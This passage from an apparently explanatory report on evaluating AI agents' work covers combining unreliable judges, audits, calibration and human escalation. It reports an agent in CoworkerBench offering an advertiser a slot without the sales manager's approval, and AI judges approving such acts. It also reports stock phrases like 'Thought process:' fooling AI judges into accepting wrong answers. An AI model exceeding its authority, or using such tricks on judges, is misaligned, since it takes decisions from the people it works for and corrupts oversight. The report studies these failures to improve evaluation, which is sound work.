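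This shows that reuse can help agents make progress, but the evidence that the methods worked came from the mathematics problems. How often agents reused a report would have been much weaker evidence, because the system was built to make them consult earlier reports, much as Moltbook's checklist made agents vote.

Agent-written papers are too new for their citation counts to support any conclusion about their quality. The mathematics manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 are about two months old, while Huang and Zhou counted citations over 17 months and Cortes and Lawrence waited seven years. The counts also have no established average to be normalized against, and nobody knows how many of the first citations will come from other agents. For now, it would be more informative to record whether the person or agent citing a paper had rerun its code or checked its proof.

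## Combining signals when the right answers are unknown

A patch may come with a thumbs-up from its user, a 6 out of 10 from an AI reviewer and a pass from the test suite. Combining these signals would be simple arithmetic if their error rates were known, but they usually aren't, because measuring them requires auditing many outputs. Several methods therefore try to estimate the error rates from the signals alone, based on how often they agree. Researchers mostly test these methods on questions with known answers, so in their results "quality" means correctness.

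### Putting scores on one scale

Reviewers can use the same scale very differently, as the six AI models that rated ICLR submissions did. Standard scores correct for this by measuring how far a score is from the reviewer's own average:

standard score = (score − reviewer's average) ÷ reviewer's standard deviation

Suppose one reviewer's scores average 4 with a standard deviation of 1, and another's average 8 with a standard deviation of 0.5. They give output X a 6 and an 8, and output Y a 5 and a 9. Both outputs have a raw average of 7. The standard scores are 2 and 0 for X, and 1 and 2 for Y, so Y ranks higher because the second reviewer's scores rarely differ much from 8.

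Ranks keep only the order of the outputs. They work for any scale, but a large gap between first and second place counts the same as a trivial one. Thresholds simplify further, turning each score into a yes or a no.

Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2026), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined the judgments of up to 33 AI models that score answers. Some models gave yes-or-no verdicts, and others gave numerical scores on different scales. The researchers rescaled the numerical scores by setting each model's 5th percentile to 0 and its 95th percentile to 1, so that one extreme score couldn't squeeze the rest into a narrow range. They then applied thresholds to turn the scores into yes-or-no votes. Thresholding loses some information. With plenty of correct answers to learn from, a regression on the full scores did 2.9–6.4 percentage points better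 than one on the votes.

All these scales are relative to the outputs being compared, so the best output in a bad batch still gets a high score. That is fine for picking one output from the batch, but the score doesn't show whether anyone should rely on that output. Putting the signals on a common scale also doesn't make them equally trustworthy.

### When a plain average is enough

The simplest way to combine rescaled signals is to average them with equal weight. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) reports one case where averaging worked very well and another where it failed. In its experiments, a model answers each question 50 or 100 times. Other models, called verifiers, score every answer, and a combining method picks the answer with the best combined score. The method's accuracy is the share of questions for which it picks a correct answer.

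On 123 olympiad mathematics problems, nine verifiers were about equally good and their errors were almost independent. Picking the answer with the highest average score was right 63.8% of the time, compared with 53.3% for picking at random and 59.7% for the best single verifier. None of the three methods that learned weights from labeled examples did better than 62.1%.

On 649 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects, the seven verifiers differed more in strength and their errors were more correlated. The average was right 51.4% of the time, slightly worse than picking at random (52.1%). There was little good evidence to combine, since even the best single verifier reached only 53.5%, and an evaluator could identify that verifier only by knowing the correct answers.

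Verifiers often differ widely in accuracy. In the study by Saad-Falcon and colleagues, the gap between the best and worst verifiers was 27–41 percentage points, depending on the test and the models used. A simple average gives the worst verifier the same weight as the best.

### Adding up likelihood ratios

If the error rates are known, Bayes' rule gives the right weights. Multiplying likelihood ratios is equivalent to adding their logarithms, so each signal adds or subtracts a fixed number of points. The table shows the natural logarithms of these ratios for the invented patch example from the first section.

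| Signal | Points if positive | Points if negative |
|---|---|---|
| User rating | +0.29 | −0.69 |
| Reviewer's approval | +0.75 | −1.39 |
| Tests | +1.15 | −2.64 |
| Still in use after 90 days | +1.28 | −2.01 |

The total starts at −0.41, the logarithm of the odds for a base rate of 40%. If the user likes the patch, the reviewer approves it and it passes the tests, the total is −0.41 + 0.29 + 0.75 + 1.15, or about 1.8. That corresponds to odds of 6 to 1, so the patch has an 86% chance of being good. If it is still in use after 90 days, the probability rises to 96%.

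If the patch fails the tests but the user and the reviewer both like it, the total is about −2.0 and the probability is only 12%. A simple majority vote would favor the patch, two to one.

| Positive signals | Negative signals | Share positive | Probability that the patch is good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating, approval, tests | None | 3 of 3 | 86% |
| Approval, tests | Rating | 2 of 3 | 69% |
| Rating, tests | Approval | 2 of 3 | 41% |
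| Tests | Rating, approval | 1 of 3 | 21% |
| Rating, approval | Tests | 2 of 3 | 12% |

Patches with two positive signals out of three can have a 12% to 69% chance of being good. A patch whose only positive signal is passing the tests is more likely to be good than one that fails the tests but is positive on the other two signals.

A signal's weight in the vote is the difference between its two entries. The tests have a weight of 3.79 and the rating has a weight of 0.98, so the tests count almost four times as much. A weighted vote of this kind is the best possible rule if the signals are conditionally independent (Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan, 2026, *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*).

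### Counting the same evidence twice

A dashboard might list one reviewer approval twice, as "AI review passed" and as "no blocking comments". Someone who treats these as two signals adds 0.75 twice, which raises the probability for a patch with a positive rating, an approval and a test pass from 86% to 93%, even though the second label adds no information about the patch. Counting the approval a third time would raise the probability to 96%, as much as 90 days of continued use would.

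In practice, one signal usually repeats only part of another. A reviewer who sees that the tests passed may approve partly for that reason, and a user who sees the approval may be more likely to give a thumbs-up. The calculation remains valid if each new likelihood ratio is estimated from outputs that already have the earlier signals. The reviewer's ratio is then the rate at which it approves good patches that passed the tests, divided by the rate at which it approves bad patches that passed them.

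Suppose the reviewer approves 87% of the good patches that pass the tests and 60% of the bad ones that do. The approval then has a likelihood ratio of 1.45 instead of 2.13. Combined with a positive rating and a test pass, it gives an 80% probability that the patch is good, instead of 86%. This correction doesn't assume that the approval and the tests are independent, but it requires having measured the reviewer on patches that passed the tests.

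### Learning accuracy from agreement

When nobody knows the error rates, the signals' agreement can reveal them under certain assumptions. Suppose three AI reviewers, A, B and C, each approve or reject the same 200 patches. Their errors are independent, and each reviewer is equally accurate on good and bad patches. Two reviewers agree when both are right or both are wrong. If *a* and *b* are the accuracies of A and B:

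agreement = a × b + (1 − a) × (1 − b)

This can be rewritten as:

2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1)

Suppose A and B agree on 74% of the patches, A and C on 66%, and B and C on 62%. The left-hand side is 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24 for the three pairs. Multiplying the two values that involve A and dividing by the third gives (2a − 1)² = 0.48 × 0.32 ÷ 0.24 = 0.64. So 2a − 1 is 0.8, and A is right 90% of the time. The same method, which doesn't require anyone to check the patches, gives 80% for B and 70% for C.

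However, the square root of 0.64 could also be −0.8. Reviewers who are right 10%, 20% and 30% of the time would agree exactly as often. All methods that learn from agreement therefore need an extra assumption, usually that most of the signals are better than chance.

### The Dawid-Skene method

Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the best-known method of this kind in 1979. It alternates between guessing which outputs are good and estimating how accurate each reviewer is. For the 200 patches, it works like this:

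1. Start by assuming that the majority is right about every patch.
2. Estimate each reviewer's accuracy by comparing its votes with the current guesses.
3. Use those accuracies and Bayes' rule to calculate a new probability for every patch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, counting each patch as partly good and partly bad according to its probability, until the numbers stop changing.

A disagrees with the majority on 22 of the 200 patches, B on 30 and C on 46, so their first accuracy estimates are 89%, 85% and 77%. The table shows how confidence in the majority's verdict changes.

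| Votes | Patches | Majority right, at the start | After one round | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 102 | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| A disagrees with B and C | 22 | 100% | 70% | 51% |
| B disagrees with A and C | 30 | 100% | 83% | 84% |
| C disagrees with A and B | 46 | 100% | 93% | 94% |

The estimates settle at 90%, 80% and 70%, the same accuracies as before. When A disagrees with both of the others, the method rates the two possible answers as almost equally likely, because A's judgment carries about as much weight as the other two combined.

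The full method estimates each reviewer's sensitivity and false-positive rate separately, along with the base rate. It sorts the outputs into two groups but cannot determine which group is the good one. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026), which uses the method to find unreliable AI verdicts, chooses the labels that agree better with the majority votes.

On real AI judges, the method often does worse than simpler ones. In Kohli's test of nine judges, it did worse than a majority vote on MNLI, and its largest gain on the other three datasets was 0.8 percentage points. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) compared it with a plain average on six datasets. It did better on two and worse on four, trailing by about 17 points on two of those four. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, it picked the correct answer less often than a plain average in all ten settings, by 5–20 points.

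Shared errors are a likely reason, because the method counts them as evidence of accuracy. Suppose reviewer A is right 90% of the time and its errors are independent of the others'. Reviewers B and C are each right 70% of the time but make mostly the same mistakes, so they agree with each other on 90% of patches. A agrees with each of them on 66%. The agreement formula would then estimate accuracy at 95% for B and C and 68% for A, so the best reviewer would get the least weight.

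### Weaver and weak supervision

Weak supervision is a family of methods for labeling data with many easily obtained but unreliable sources. Saad-Falcon and colleagues adapted it to verifiers in a system called Weaver. To test how much good weights could help, they first learned the weights from correct labels for all the answers. The weighted combinations picked a correct answer up to 11.2 percentage points more often than a plain average did. But with labels for only 1% of the questions, the accuracy of these methods dropped by 20.1% on average.

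Weaver uses a small labeled sample only for simple quantities such as the base rate, and learns the verifiers' error rates from pairs of votes. If the errors of two signals are conditionally independent, then:

share with both positive = base rate × (sensitivity 1 × sensitivity 2) + (1 − base rate) × (false-positive rate 1 × false-positive rate 2)

In the patch example, the reviewer and the tests should both be positive for 0.40 × 0.85 × 0.95 + 0.60 × 0.40 × 0.30, or 39.5%, of patches. Anyone can observe the actual share by counting the patches where both are positive. A similar equation gives how often each signal is positive overall. For the reviewer, this is 0.40 × 0.85 + 0.60 × 0.40, or 58%.

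When the base rate is known, three signals have six unknown error rates and provide six equations, one for each signal and one for each pair. With more than three signals, there are more equations than unknowns, and Weaver searches for the error rates that best fit the equations. It then uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each answer is correct.

A verifier that approves nearly everything provides little information and makes the equations harder to solve. When between 20% and 80% of answers are correct, Weaver first drops verifiers that approve fewer than 20% or more than 80% of answers. In one comparison, this raised accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, from 52.0% to 72.7%.

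Weaver's advantage over a plain average depends on which average it is compared with. The table shows accuracy averaged over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge, with 100 answers per question from Llama 3.3 70B. The "most common answer" method picks the answer the model gave most often, without using any verifiers.

| Method | Saad-Falcon and colleagues | Lee and colleagues |
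|---|---|---|
| One answer, no selection | 68.4% | 68.2% |
| Most common answer | 72.2% | 72.6% |
| Plain average of verifiers | 69.1% | 82.4% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 85.7% |
| Always picking a correct answer if there is one | 91.9% | 90.5% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues averaged only the ten verifiers with the highest scores on a public leaderboard. When Lee and colleagues averaged all the verifiers available for the task, Weaver's lead over the plain average shrank from 18.6 points to 3.3. They also reran Weaver's published code and got 64.1% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 72.1% in the Weaver paper's results table. Weaver still beat the plain average on all four tests, but most of the gain over a single answer came from having many verifiers rather than from weighting them.

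With answers from a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, Weaver was clearly better than the plain average on three of five tests, equal on one and slightly worse on another. When Lee and colleagues mixed questions from all five tests, Weaver picked a correct answer from the smaller model for 60.1% of them, and the plain average did so for 63.0%. A verifier can be good at mathematics and poor at biology, so one fixed weight may suit neither. Anyone combining signals about patches, proofs and reports would face a similar problem.

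### FUSE and a check for dependence

The pairwise equations fail if the verifiers share errors, and it would help to know when that happens. Lee and colleagues derive a check that needs no labels. It uses covariance, which measures how much two signals move together across outputs, and an extension of covariance to three signals. Choose a signal *k*, and for every pair of other signals *i* and *j* calculate:

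ratio = three-way covariance of *i*, *j* and *k* ÷ covariance of *i* and *j*

If any three signals are conditionally independent, the ratio depends only on *k* and the base rate, so it should be the same for every pair.

In the patch example, with the tests as *k*, the ratio is 0.13 for all three pairs of the other signals. Suppose a persuasive description often wins over both the user and the reviewer, so that 36% of bad patches get both a positive rating and an approval, instead of 24%. The ratio for that pair becomes −0.17, but stays at 0.13 for the other two. Someone who knew nothing about the patches' quality could tell from this mismatch that something was wrong.

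Lee and colleagues built this check into their method, FUSE. It first adjusts the threshold at which each verifier's score counts as a yes, to make the ratios as equal as possible. It then uses an older spectral method to estimate each verifier's sensitivity and false-positive rate from the covariances. Finally, it uses these estimates to calculate provisional probabilities for the answers, and fits a weighted combination of the original scores to those probabilities.

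The first and last stages seem to be worth including. The spectral method alone did worse than a plain average in 7 of 10 settings, while FUSE beat the average in all 10. FUSE also won 19 of 30 comparisons with three methods, including Weaver, that had labels for 5% of the questions. It won five and lost five of the comparisons with Weaver, so the small labeled sample gave Weaver no consistent advantage.

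The gains were smaller on harder questions. FUSE reached 54.3% on Humanity's Last Exam, the best of any method tested but only 2.2 points better than picking at random. It tied with the plain average on the olympiad problems, where the verifiers were so similar that the average was already close to ideal.

Unequal ratios prove that signals are dependent, but signals can have equal ratios without measuring quality. If every signal responded to how persuasive an output is, and the signals were otherwise independent, they would pass the check. FUSE would then estimate how well each signal detects persuasiveness rather than quality.

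### Modeling shared causes of error

Another approach is to model the judges' shared errors explicitly. CARE, a method from Zhao and colleagues, assumes that a few hidden factors influence many judges' scores at once. One is the output's quality, and others, called confounders, might be its length or writing style. CARE uses how the scores vary together to separate patterns shared by most judges from links between particular judges. It must then identify which shared pattern is quality, and by default it picks the strongest.

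In a dataset of ICLR 2024 reviews, the first confounder that CARE found had a correlation of 0.49 with text length. CARE found it without length being specified in advance, unlike the style control that chatbot leaderboards use. It is still uncertain whether length itself influenced the judges, since it could accompany something else that did.

CARE has one version for numerical scores and another for yes-or-no verdicts and preferences. On six datasets with numerical scores, the typical error of the first version was 5–33% lower than that of a plain average. The second version was more accurate than the average on all six datasets with verdicts or preferences. Its largest gain was in comparisons of summaries, where accuracy rose from 68.3% to 81.4%. The first version did worse than the average on three of the six verdict and preference datasets.

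CARE also partly protected against deliberate tricks that use stock phrases, which can fool AI judges into accepting a wrong answer. With the phrase "Thought process:", a majority vote among the judges accepted 67.4% of the wrong answers, while CARE accepted none. With "Solution", the majority vote accepted 55.8% and CARE accepted 37.1%.

The assumption that quality is the strongest common factor may be reasonable for short answers, where the judges can see most of what matters. It is more doubtful for a long report, because most AI reviewers might respond more to its polish than to errors hidden in the data. CARE would then label polish as quality and discount the few reviewers who examined the data more closely. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of outputs with human ratings to identify the right factor when the assumption is doubtful.

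Balasubramanian and colleagues model the dependence between each pair of judges. They prove that a method that assumes independence can keep making mistakes no matter how many judges it combines, even if every judge is better than chance.

Suppose 20 AI reviewers judge patches, of which 40% are good. Each reviewer approves 30% of bad patches, independently of the others. On four fifths of the good patches, each reviewer has a 90% chance of approving. The other fifth are written in an unfamiliar style, which lowers every reviewer's chance of approving to 10%. Overall, each reviewer approves 74% of good patches and 30% of bad ones.

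If only two reviewers approve a patch, combining the 20 likelihood ratios gives it less than a one-in-ten-million chance of being good. The correct probability is 58%. Two approvals is low even for a bad patch, which usually gets about six, but it is the number expected for a good patch in an unfamiliar style. Adding more reviewers would push the incorrect estimate even closer to zero.

Models that allow for such patterns also did better on real data than a weighted vote that assumes independence. With six AI judges, accuracy rose from 82% to 90% at judging whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% at detecting toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% at recognizing correct summaries. These models have far more quantities to estimate, including one for every pair of judges in each of the two classes. Balasubramanian and colleagues used 1,000–3,000 unlabeled items for each task, which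 may be more than a small project has.

### When a signal is missing

Most outputs lack some signals, for example because the user didn't leave a rating, the reviewer's software crashed or the patch is only a week old. In the patch example, adding zero points for a missing signal is correct only if the signal is equally likely to be missing for good and bad outputs.

Treating a missing rating as a thumbs-down is often a mistake. In the earlier example of non-response, 2% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users left a rating. A missing rating therefore has a likelihood ratio of 0.98 ÷ 0.90, or 1.09, which raises the probability that a patch is good from 40% to 42%. Treating it as a thumbs-down would lower the probability to 25%.

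The effect can be much larger when people order a check because they already have doubts. Suppose a team sends 10% of good patches and 40% of bad ones to a security expert. Being sent to the expert then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25, which lowers the probability that a patch is good from 40% to 14% before the expert opens it. Even if the expert clears the patch, it may still be less likely to be good than a patch nobody worried about.

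Lee and colleagues were also missing some scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, 8.6% of the verifiers' scores were missing, mainly because requests failed, models refused for safety reasons or the text was too long. They replaced each missing score with 0, as if the verifier had found the answer completely wrong. This method is simple, but it penalizes long answers and answers on sensitive topics, which aren't necessarily poor.

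A better solution is to record every signal as positive, negative or missing, and give each result its own likelihood ratio. For tests, it may be worth separating those that nobody ran from those that crashed, since a crash is more likely to be caused by the patch.

### Mixing different kinds of evidence

The experiments with Weaver, FUSE and CARE mostly combined AI models that judged the same text. Zhao and colleagues came closest to combining different kinds of signals when they added programs to a panel of AI judges. GPT-4o wrote 30 small programs to score answers on qualities such as structure, readability and relevance. CARE did best with eight of them added, when its error was 15.2% lower than a majority vote's. Zhao and colleagues chose which programs to add by checking each against labeled examples. The programs measured features of the text, so the result is weak evidence about the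 effect of adding a real test suite, let alone user ratings or later use.

Ratings, tests and later use go wrong for different reasons, so their errors could be less correlated than those of a panel of AI models. Tests miss inputs that nobody thought of, users give flattering answers higher ratings, and bad code can stay in use because maintainers leave old code alone. The independence assumption could therefore be more realistic for the four signals in the patch example than for nine language models reading the same patch.

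Learning from agreement between two signals requires many outputs that have both, and some signals are rare. In the study of Google developers described earlier, users rated 0.6% of turns. At that rate, 10,000 outputs would yield 60 ratings, and an estimate of how often the ratings agree with the tests would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points. That is too imprecise to be useful, because small differences in agreement can change the estimated accuracies considerably.

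The other problem is that the signals measure different kinds of quality. A method that estimates a single hidden quality will measure whatever most of its signals have in common. If someone combines five AI reviewers, one rating and one test suite, the estimate will probably reflect what the AI reviewers favor, and the tests will look inaccurate whenever they disagree with the reviewers.

Detecting this requires some outputs with trusted labels. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* (2026) finds that a small number of labels is usually better used to calibrate all the judges than to choose the most accurate few.

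## Using a few trusted labels and results that arrive late

A trusted label is a verdict from an audit, in which someone with enough time and expertise checks an output thoroughly. A team might be able to audit only a few hundred of every ten thousand outputs, but that can be enough to measure a cheap AI judge's error. In this section, a "good" output meets the auditors' criteria, which may cover correctness, usefulness or both.

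### Correcting a judge with a small audit

Suppose a judge passes 80% of an agent's 10,000 outputs. Experts then audit a random 200 of the 10,000. The judge passed 81% of these 200, but the experts find only 70% good, so the judge's pass rate on the sample was 11 points too high. Subtracting 11 points from 80% gives an estimate that 69% of all the outputs are good.

This is the simplest case of a method that Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed for combining a few reliable measurements with many machine predictions:

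estimate = judge's pass rate on all outputs + (share good in the audit − judge's pass rate in the audit)

The method requires no assumptions about how the judge works or how biased it is. The audit alone would give 70%, which is also an unbiased estimate. The judge's verdicts help by showing whether the random sample happened to be unusual. The judge passed a slightly higher share of the audited outputs than of the whole set, so the sample was probably a little better than average.

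The precision of the estimate depends on how often the judge and the auditors disagree. Suppose the audit gave these results:

| | Judge passed | Judge failed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 135 | 5 | 140 |
| Bad | 27 | 33 | 60 |

Give each audited output a difference of +1 if the judge failed a good output, −1 if it passed a bad one, and 0 if it was right. The differences average −0.11 and have a variance of 0.148. The judge's verdicts on all outputs have a variance of 0.80 × 0.20, or 0.16. The 95% confidence interval is:

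estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of differences ÷ number audited + variance of verdicts ÷ number judged)

Here the estimate is 69% ± 5.4 percentage points, compared with 70% ± 6.4 for the audit alone. Almost all the remaining uncertainty comes from the 200 audits. Running the judge on a million outputs would narrow the margin only from 5.4 to 5.3 points.

### Why the audit must be random

The calculation is valid only if the audited outputs come from the same distribution as the rest. If the experts rechecked only outputs that the judge had failed, they would find that about 13% of them (5 of 38) were good. Applying that rate to all 2,000 failed outputs would add about 260 good ones to the 8,000 that passed, for an estimate of 83%. This would move the estimate in the wrong direction, because the experts would not have checked any of the outputs that passed, some of which were bad.

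A team can still audit risky outputs more often than others, as long as it knows each output's chance of selection and weights the results accordingly. But an audit from last quarter may not apply to this quarter's outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also require the judge to be independent of the audited data. If a team adjusts the judge's instructions until they work well on those 200 outputs, it needs a new sample to measure the judge's remaining errors.

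Even a small change to the judge can make a correction measured before the change useless. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of AI systems that write medical notes, in which changing only the judge's instruction raised the share of suspected errors the judge confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%.

These requirements are easier to meet in experiments than in practice. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) studies both direct and AI-assisted audits, but only on multiple-choice questions with known answers, and it assumes a representative sample and a stable judge. *Statistically Reliable LLM-Based Ranking Evaluation via Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) is closer to ordinary use because it tests its method on a live product as well as a public benchmark. It also solves the practical problem that people label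 individual documents, while the score applies to the whole list of search results. Audits of long reports have a similar mismatch if experts check single claims but the team wants a verdict on each report.

A human check can show that an AI judge is too lenient. *CoworkerBench* (Barres, Mekala and colleagues, 2026) puts an AI agent in a simulated office for a day, and an AI judge decides whether it passed each item on a checklist. The judge gave the same verdict as human reviewers on 94.7% of 150 runs. The other eight were all runs that the judge passed and the reviewers failed. If the 150 runs were a random sample, correcting for such errors would lower the average pass rate by about 5 points. Having the judge grade the same runs repeatedly would not have revealed this, because it repeated its own verdict 98.1% of the time.

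### Comparing two agents

A correction measured on one agent may not fit another. In the example, the judge passes 96% of good outputs and 45% of bad ones. If 90% of another agent's outputs are good and the judge has the same error rates, the judge will pass 91% of that agent's outputs. This overstates the second agent's score by 1 point, compared with 11 for the first, so the two agents appear 10 points apart when the real gap is 20. Subtracting 11 points from both scores would leave the gap at 10. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) therefore describes comparisons as more fragile than estimates for a single model.

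Another way to correct the pass rate uses the judge's error rates directly:

share good = (pass rate − false-positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the first agent, this gives (0.80 − 0.45) ÷ (0.964 − 0.45), or 68%, close to the earlier 69%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) also shows when the raw pass rate is too high or too low. For this judge, it is too high if the true share of good outputs is below 93% and too low if the share is above that. The formula can adjust for different base rates, but it assumes that the judge's error rates are the same for both agents, so the safest approach is to audit some outputs from each.

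This is still needed when the judge and the auditors usually agree. If they agree on 95% of each agent's outputs, the judge's score for an agent could still be up to 5 points too high or too low, so the judge could rank two agents in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 10 points apart.

### How many audits a judge can save

In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that a judge that does better than guessing, but is wrong at least as often as the agent fails, can save at most half the trusted labels needed for a given precision. A team that would have needed 1,000 trusted labels without the judge still needs at least 500 with it, however many outputs the judge reviews.

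The limit follows from the correlation, ρ, between the judge's verdicts and the truth:

largest possible saving factor = 1 ÷ (1 − ρ²)

When the judge errs at least as often as the agent fails, ρ² can't exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most halve the number of audits needed. Suppose 90% of an agent's outputs are good, and the judge is right 90% of the time. In a favorable case, the judge catches all the bad outputs and wrongly fails an equal number of good ones. Then ρ² is 0.44, and the judge reduces 1,000 audits to about 560. In an unfavorable case, the judge passes everything, which still makes it right 90% of the time but saves no audits.

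The judge in the earlier example is wrong on 16% of outputs, while the agent fails on 30%, but using the judge only modestly reduces the number of audits needed. With the best possible weight on the judge's evidence, 200 audits are about as informative as 310 without it.

When Dorner and colleagues tested AI judges on multiple-choice questions and chatbot comparisons, the saving factor stayed below 2 in nearly every case and was often much lower. The exceptions occurred when strong models judged considerably weaker ones. Earlier studies they reviewed rarely found that effective sample size grew by more than 50%.

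The proof applies to audits chosen uniformly at random, so better sampling could help somewhat. More importantly, the limit assumes that judging is about as hard as doing the task. If the judge makes only a tenth as many errors as the agent, the limit rises from 2 to 20. A program could therefore save many audits when checking a solution is much easier for it than finding one is for the agent. The limit is most relevant for open-ended work by the newest agents, where the available judges are no more capable than the agents.

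### When the auditors are wrong or disagree

Everything so far has assumed that the auditors are always right. Even random errors by the auditors bias the estimate. Suppose they wrongly reject 10% of good outputs and wrongly accept 10% of bad ones. A sample that is actually 70% good will then look 66% good, because the auditors wrongly reject 7% of the sample and wrongly accept only 3%.

Auditors should also label each output before they see the judge's verdict. Abou Mrad and colleagues cite a study in which incorrect AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists reading mammograms. In the worked example, if seeing the verdict led auditors to accept 9 of the 27 bad outputs that the judge had passed, the estimate would rise from 69% to 73.5%, making the judge look better than it is.

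A subjective quality may have no single correct rating. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed human ratings of code summaries, code readability and commit messages (notes that describe code changes). Six people rated each commit message from 0 to 4 on how well it described its change. All six gave the same score for only 8.5% of messages, and for 45% the highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart.

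Studies often combine such ratings into a median and treat it as correct. This can make an AI judge look better than people. On summaries where every rater gave a different score for content, GPT-4-turbo's agreement with the median was 0.41–0.45, on a scale where 1 is perfect, while the raters' agreement with each other was about zero. But when He and colleagues put one rater in the judge's place and used the others to determine which summaries were disputed, that person had an advantage of similar size. Choosing summaries because certain raters disagreed guarantees that those raters will look inconsistent, which makes anyone outside the group look good by comparison.

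Across all items, the best judges from the original studies agreed less well with the median human rating than a single human rater did with the median of the other raters, though for code readability the difference could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently do better. An audit of subjective qualities should therefore include several independent ratings of the same outputs. Averaging them is reasonable when people have different but defensible tastes, but someone needs to settle a disagreement about a fact, such as whether a medical note includes an instruction.

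### Errors that nobody flags

Many teams audit only the outputs that a judge flags as bad or uncertain, so they can't learn how many errors the judge misses. Abou Mrad and colleagues illustrate the danger with an invented set of 100 medical notes, five of them unsafe. A judge that misses all five and wrongly flags five safe notes still agrees with clinicians on 90% of the notes.

Real judges can come close to this. The same article cites an evaluation of medical advice for children in which AI judges, asked for a pass-or-fail verdict, passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated unsafe. The article recommends that clinicians review a random sample of unflagged cases without seeing the judge's verdict. It doesn't report results from such an audit, so it gives no estimate of how many missed errors one would find.

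The number of audits limits what a clean result can show. If experts check a random 200 of the 8,000 outputs that a judge passed and find no bad ones, the true share could still be as high as 1.5% (at 95% confidence), or 120 outputs. To check for a rare but serious fault, a team may need thousands of audits or a separate sample from high-risk cases.

*CoworkerBench* suggests that judges often miss errors because they don't recognize them as errors. Barres and colleagues asked five AI models whether an agent had handled a workday well, without showing them the checklist used to grade it. Four of the models rejected only 22–38% of the runs that failed the checklist. In 47% of the failures they missed, their explanation didn't mention the act that caused the failure. In another 39%, it described the act and approved of it. For example, when an agent offered an advertiser a broadcast slot without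 the sales manager's approval, one model wrote that the agent had the authority to schedule the slot. Asking the judge to report its doubts would not bring these cases to a person's attention.

### From a batch to a single output

To decide whether to rely on a particular output, a user needs a calibrated probability that it is good, not just an estimate that 69% of all outputs are good. If the probabilities are calibrated, about 80% of the outputs given a probability of 80% will be good.

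The audit also shows how likely an output is to be good, given the judge's verdict. Of the 162 audited outputs that the judge passed, 135 were good, so an output that passes has an 83% chance of being good, compared with 13% for one that fails. If the judge also states how confident it is, the same audit can show how often outputs are good at each level of confidence. Suppose the judge's stated probabilities compare with the audit results as follows.

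| Judge's stated probability of being good | Outputs audited | Good | Calibrated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 110 | 97 | 88% |
| 80% | 52 | 38 | 73% |
| 20% | 38 | 5 | 13% |

A new output with a stated probability of 98% should therefore get a corrected probability of 88%. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between the stated and observed figures weighted by the number of outputs, is 8.5 percentage points. Small groups make the corrections imprecise. For example, the 73% in the middle row has a standard error of about 6 points.

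A useful judge must be well calibrated and must also separate good outputs from bad ones. In this example, a judge that gave every output a 70% chance would be well calibrated, but it wouldn't help anyone choose between them.

More detailed methods adjust for features of the output as well as the judge's score. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* models how the difference between human and AI ratings varies with features of the answer. This improved six AI judges' calibration and agreement with human ratings on two benchmarks.

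The same check applies to a probability that combines several signals. In the patch example, a positive rating, an approval and a test pass together gave an 86% chance that a patch was good. If experts audited 100 patches with that combination and found only 70 good, the likely reason would be that the signals share errors. Until the team had a better model, it should give such patches a 70% probability of being good.

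### Sending uncertain cases to a person

With calibrated confidence, a team can accept the judge's clear verdicts and escalate the rest to a stronger judge or a person. The hard part is choosing the confidence cutoff. Suppose the team wants at most 20% of the approvals it accepts to be wrong. In the table above, 17% of all 162 approvals were wrong, but with a sample of this size the true rate could plausibly be 21%, so accepting them all might miss the target. Of the 110 approvals with a stated probability of 98%, 12% were wrong, and the true rate is probably no higher than 17%. The team should therefore accept only the approvals at 98% and escalate the others, about a quarter of all outputs.

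Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, turned this reasoning into a method with a guarantee. The judge's task is to choose the better of two texts, and the user sets a target for how often it should agree with people. The method works as follows:

1. Collect human verdicts on a calibration set, usually 500 cases.
2. Start with a very strict confidence cutoff and lower it step by step.
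3. At each step, calculate an upper limit on the judge's true rate of disagreement with people, allowing for the size of the sample.
4. Stop at the last cutoff where this limit is still within the target.

If new cases resemble the calibration set, the cutoff meets the target with 90% probability.

The judges' own confidence was unreliable. On one benchmark, the expected calibration error of GPT-4-turbo's probabilities was about 22 percentage points. Jung and colleagues reduced it to 9.5 points by running the judge five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and measuring how much the answers agreed.

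They also saved money by starting with a cheap model and passing uncertain cases to better ones. With a target of 90% agreement on comparisons of summaries, the three models judged 55.7% of cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions. Accepting GPT-4's confidence without adjustment covered 89.6% of cases but met the target in only 42% of repetitions. All three models are now old, and newer ones could presumably judge more cases at the same target.

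People must judge the remaining 44% of cases, which are harder than average. In a separate test on chatbot answers, human raters agreed with each other 81.5% of the time on cases the models declined to judge, compared with 90.2% on cases the models did judge. So one person's verdict on an escalated case may not be a very trustworthy label.

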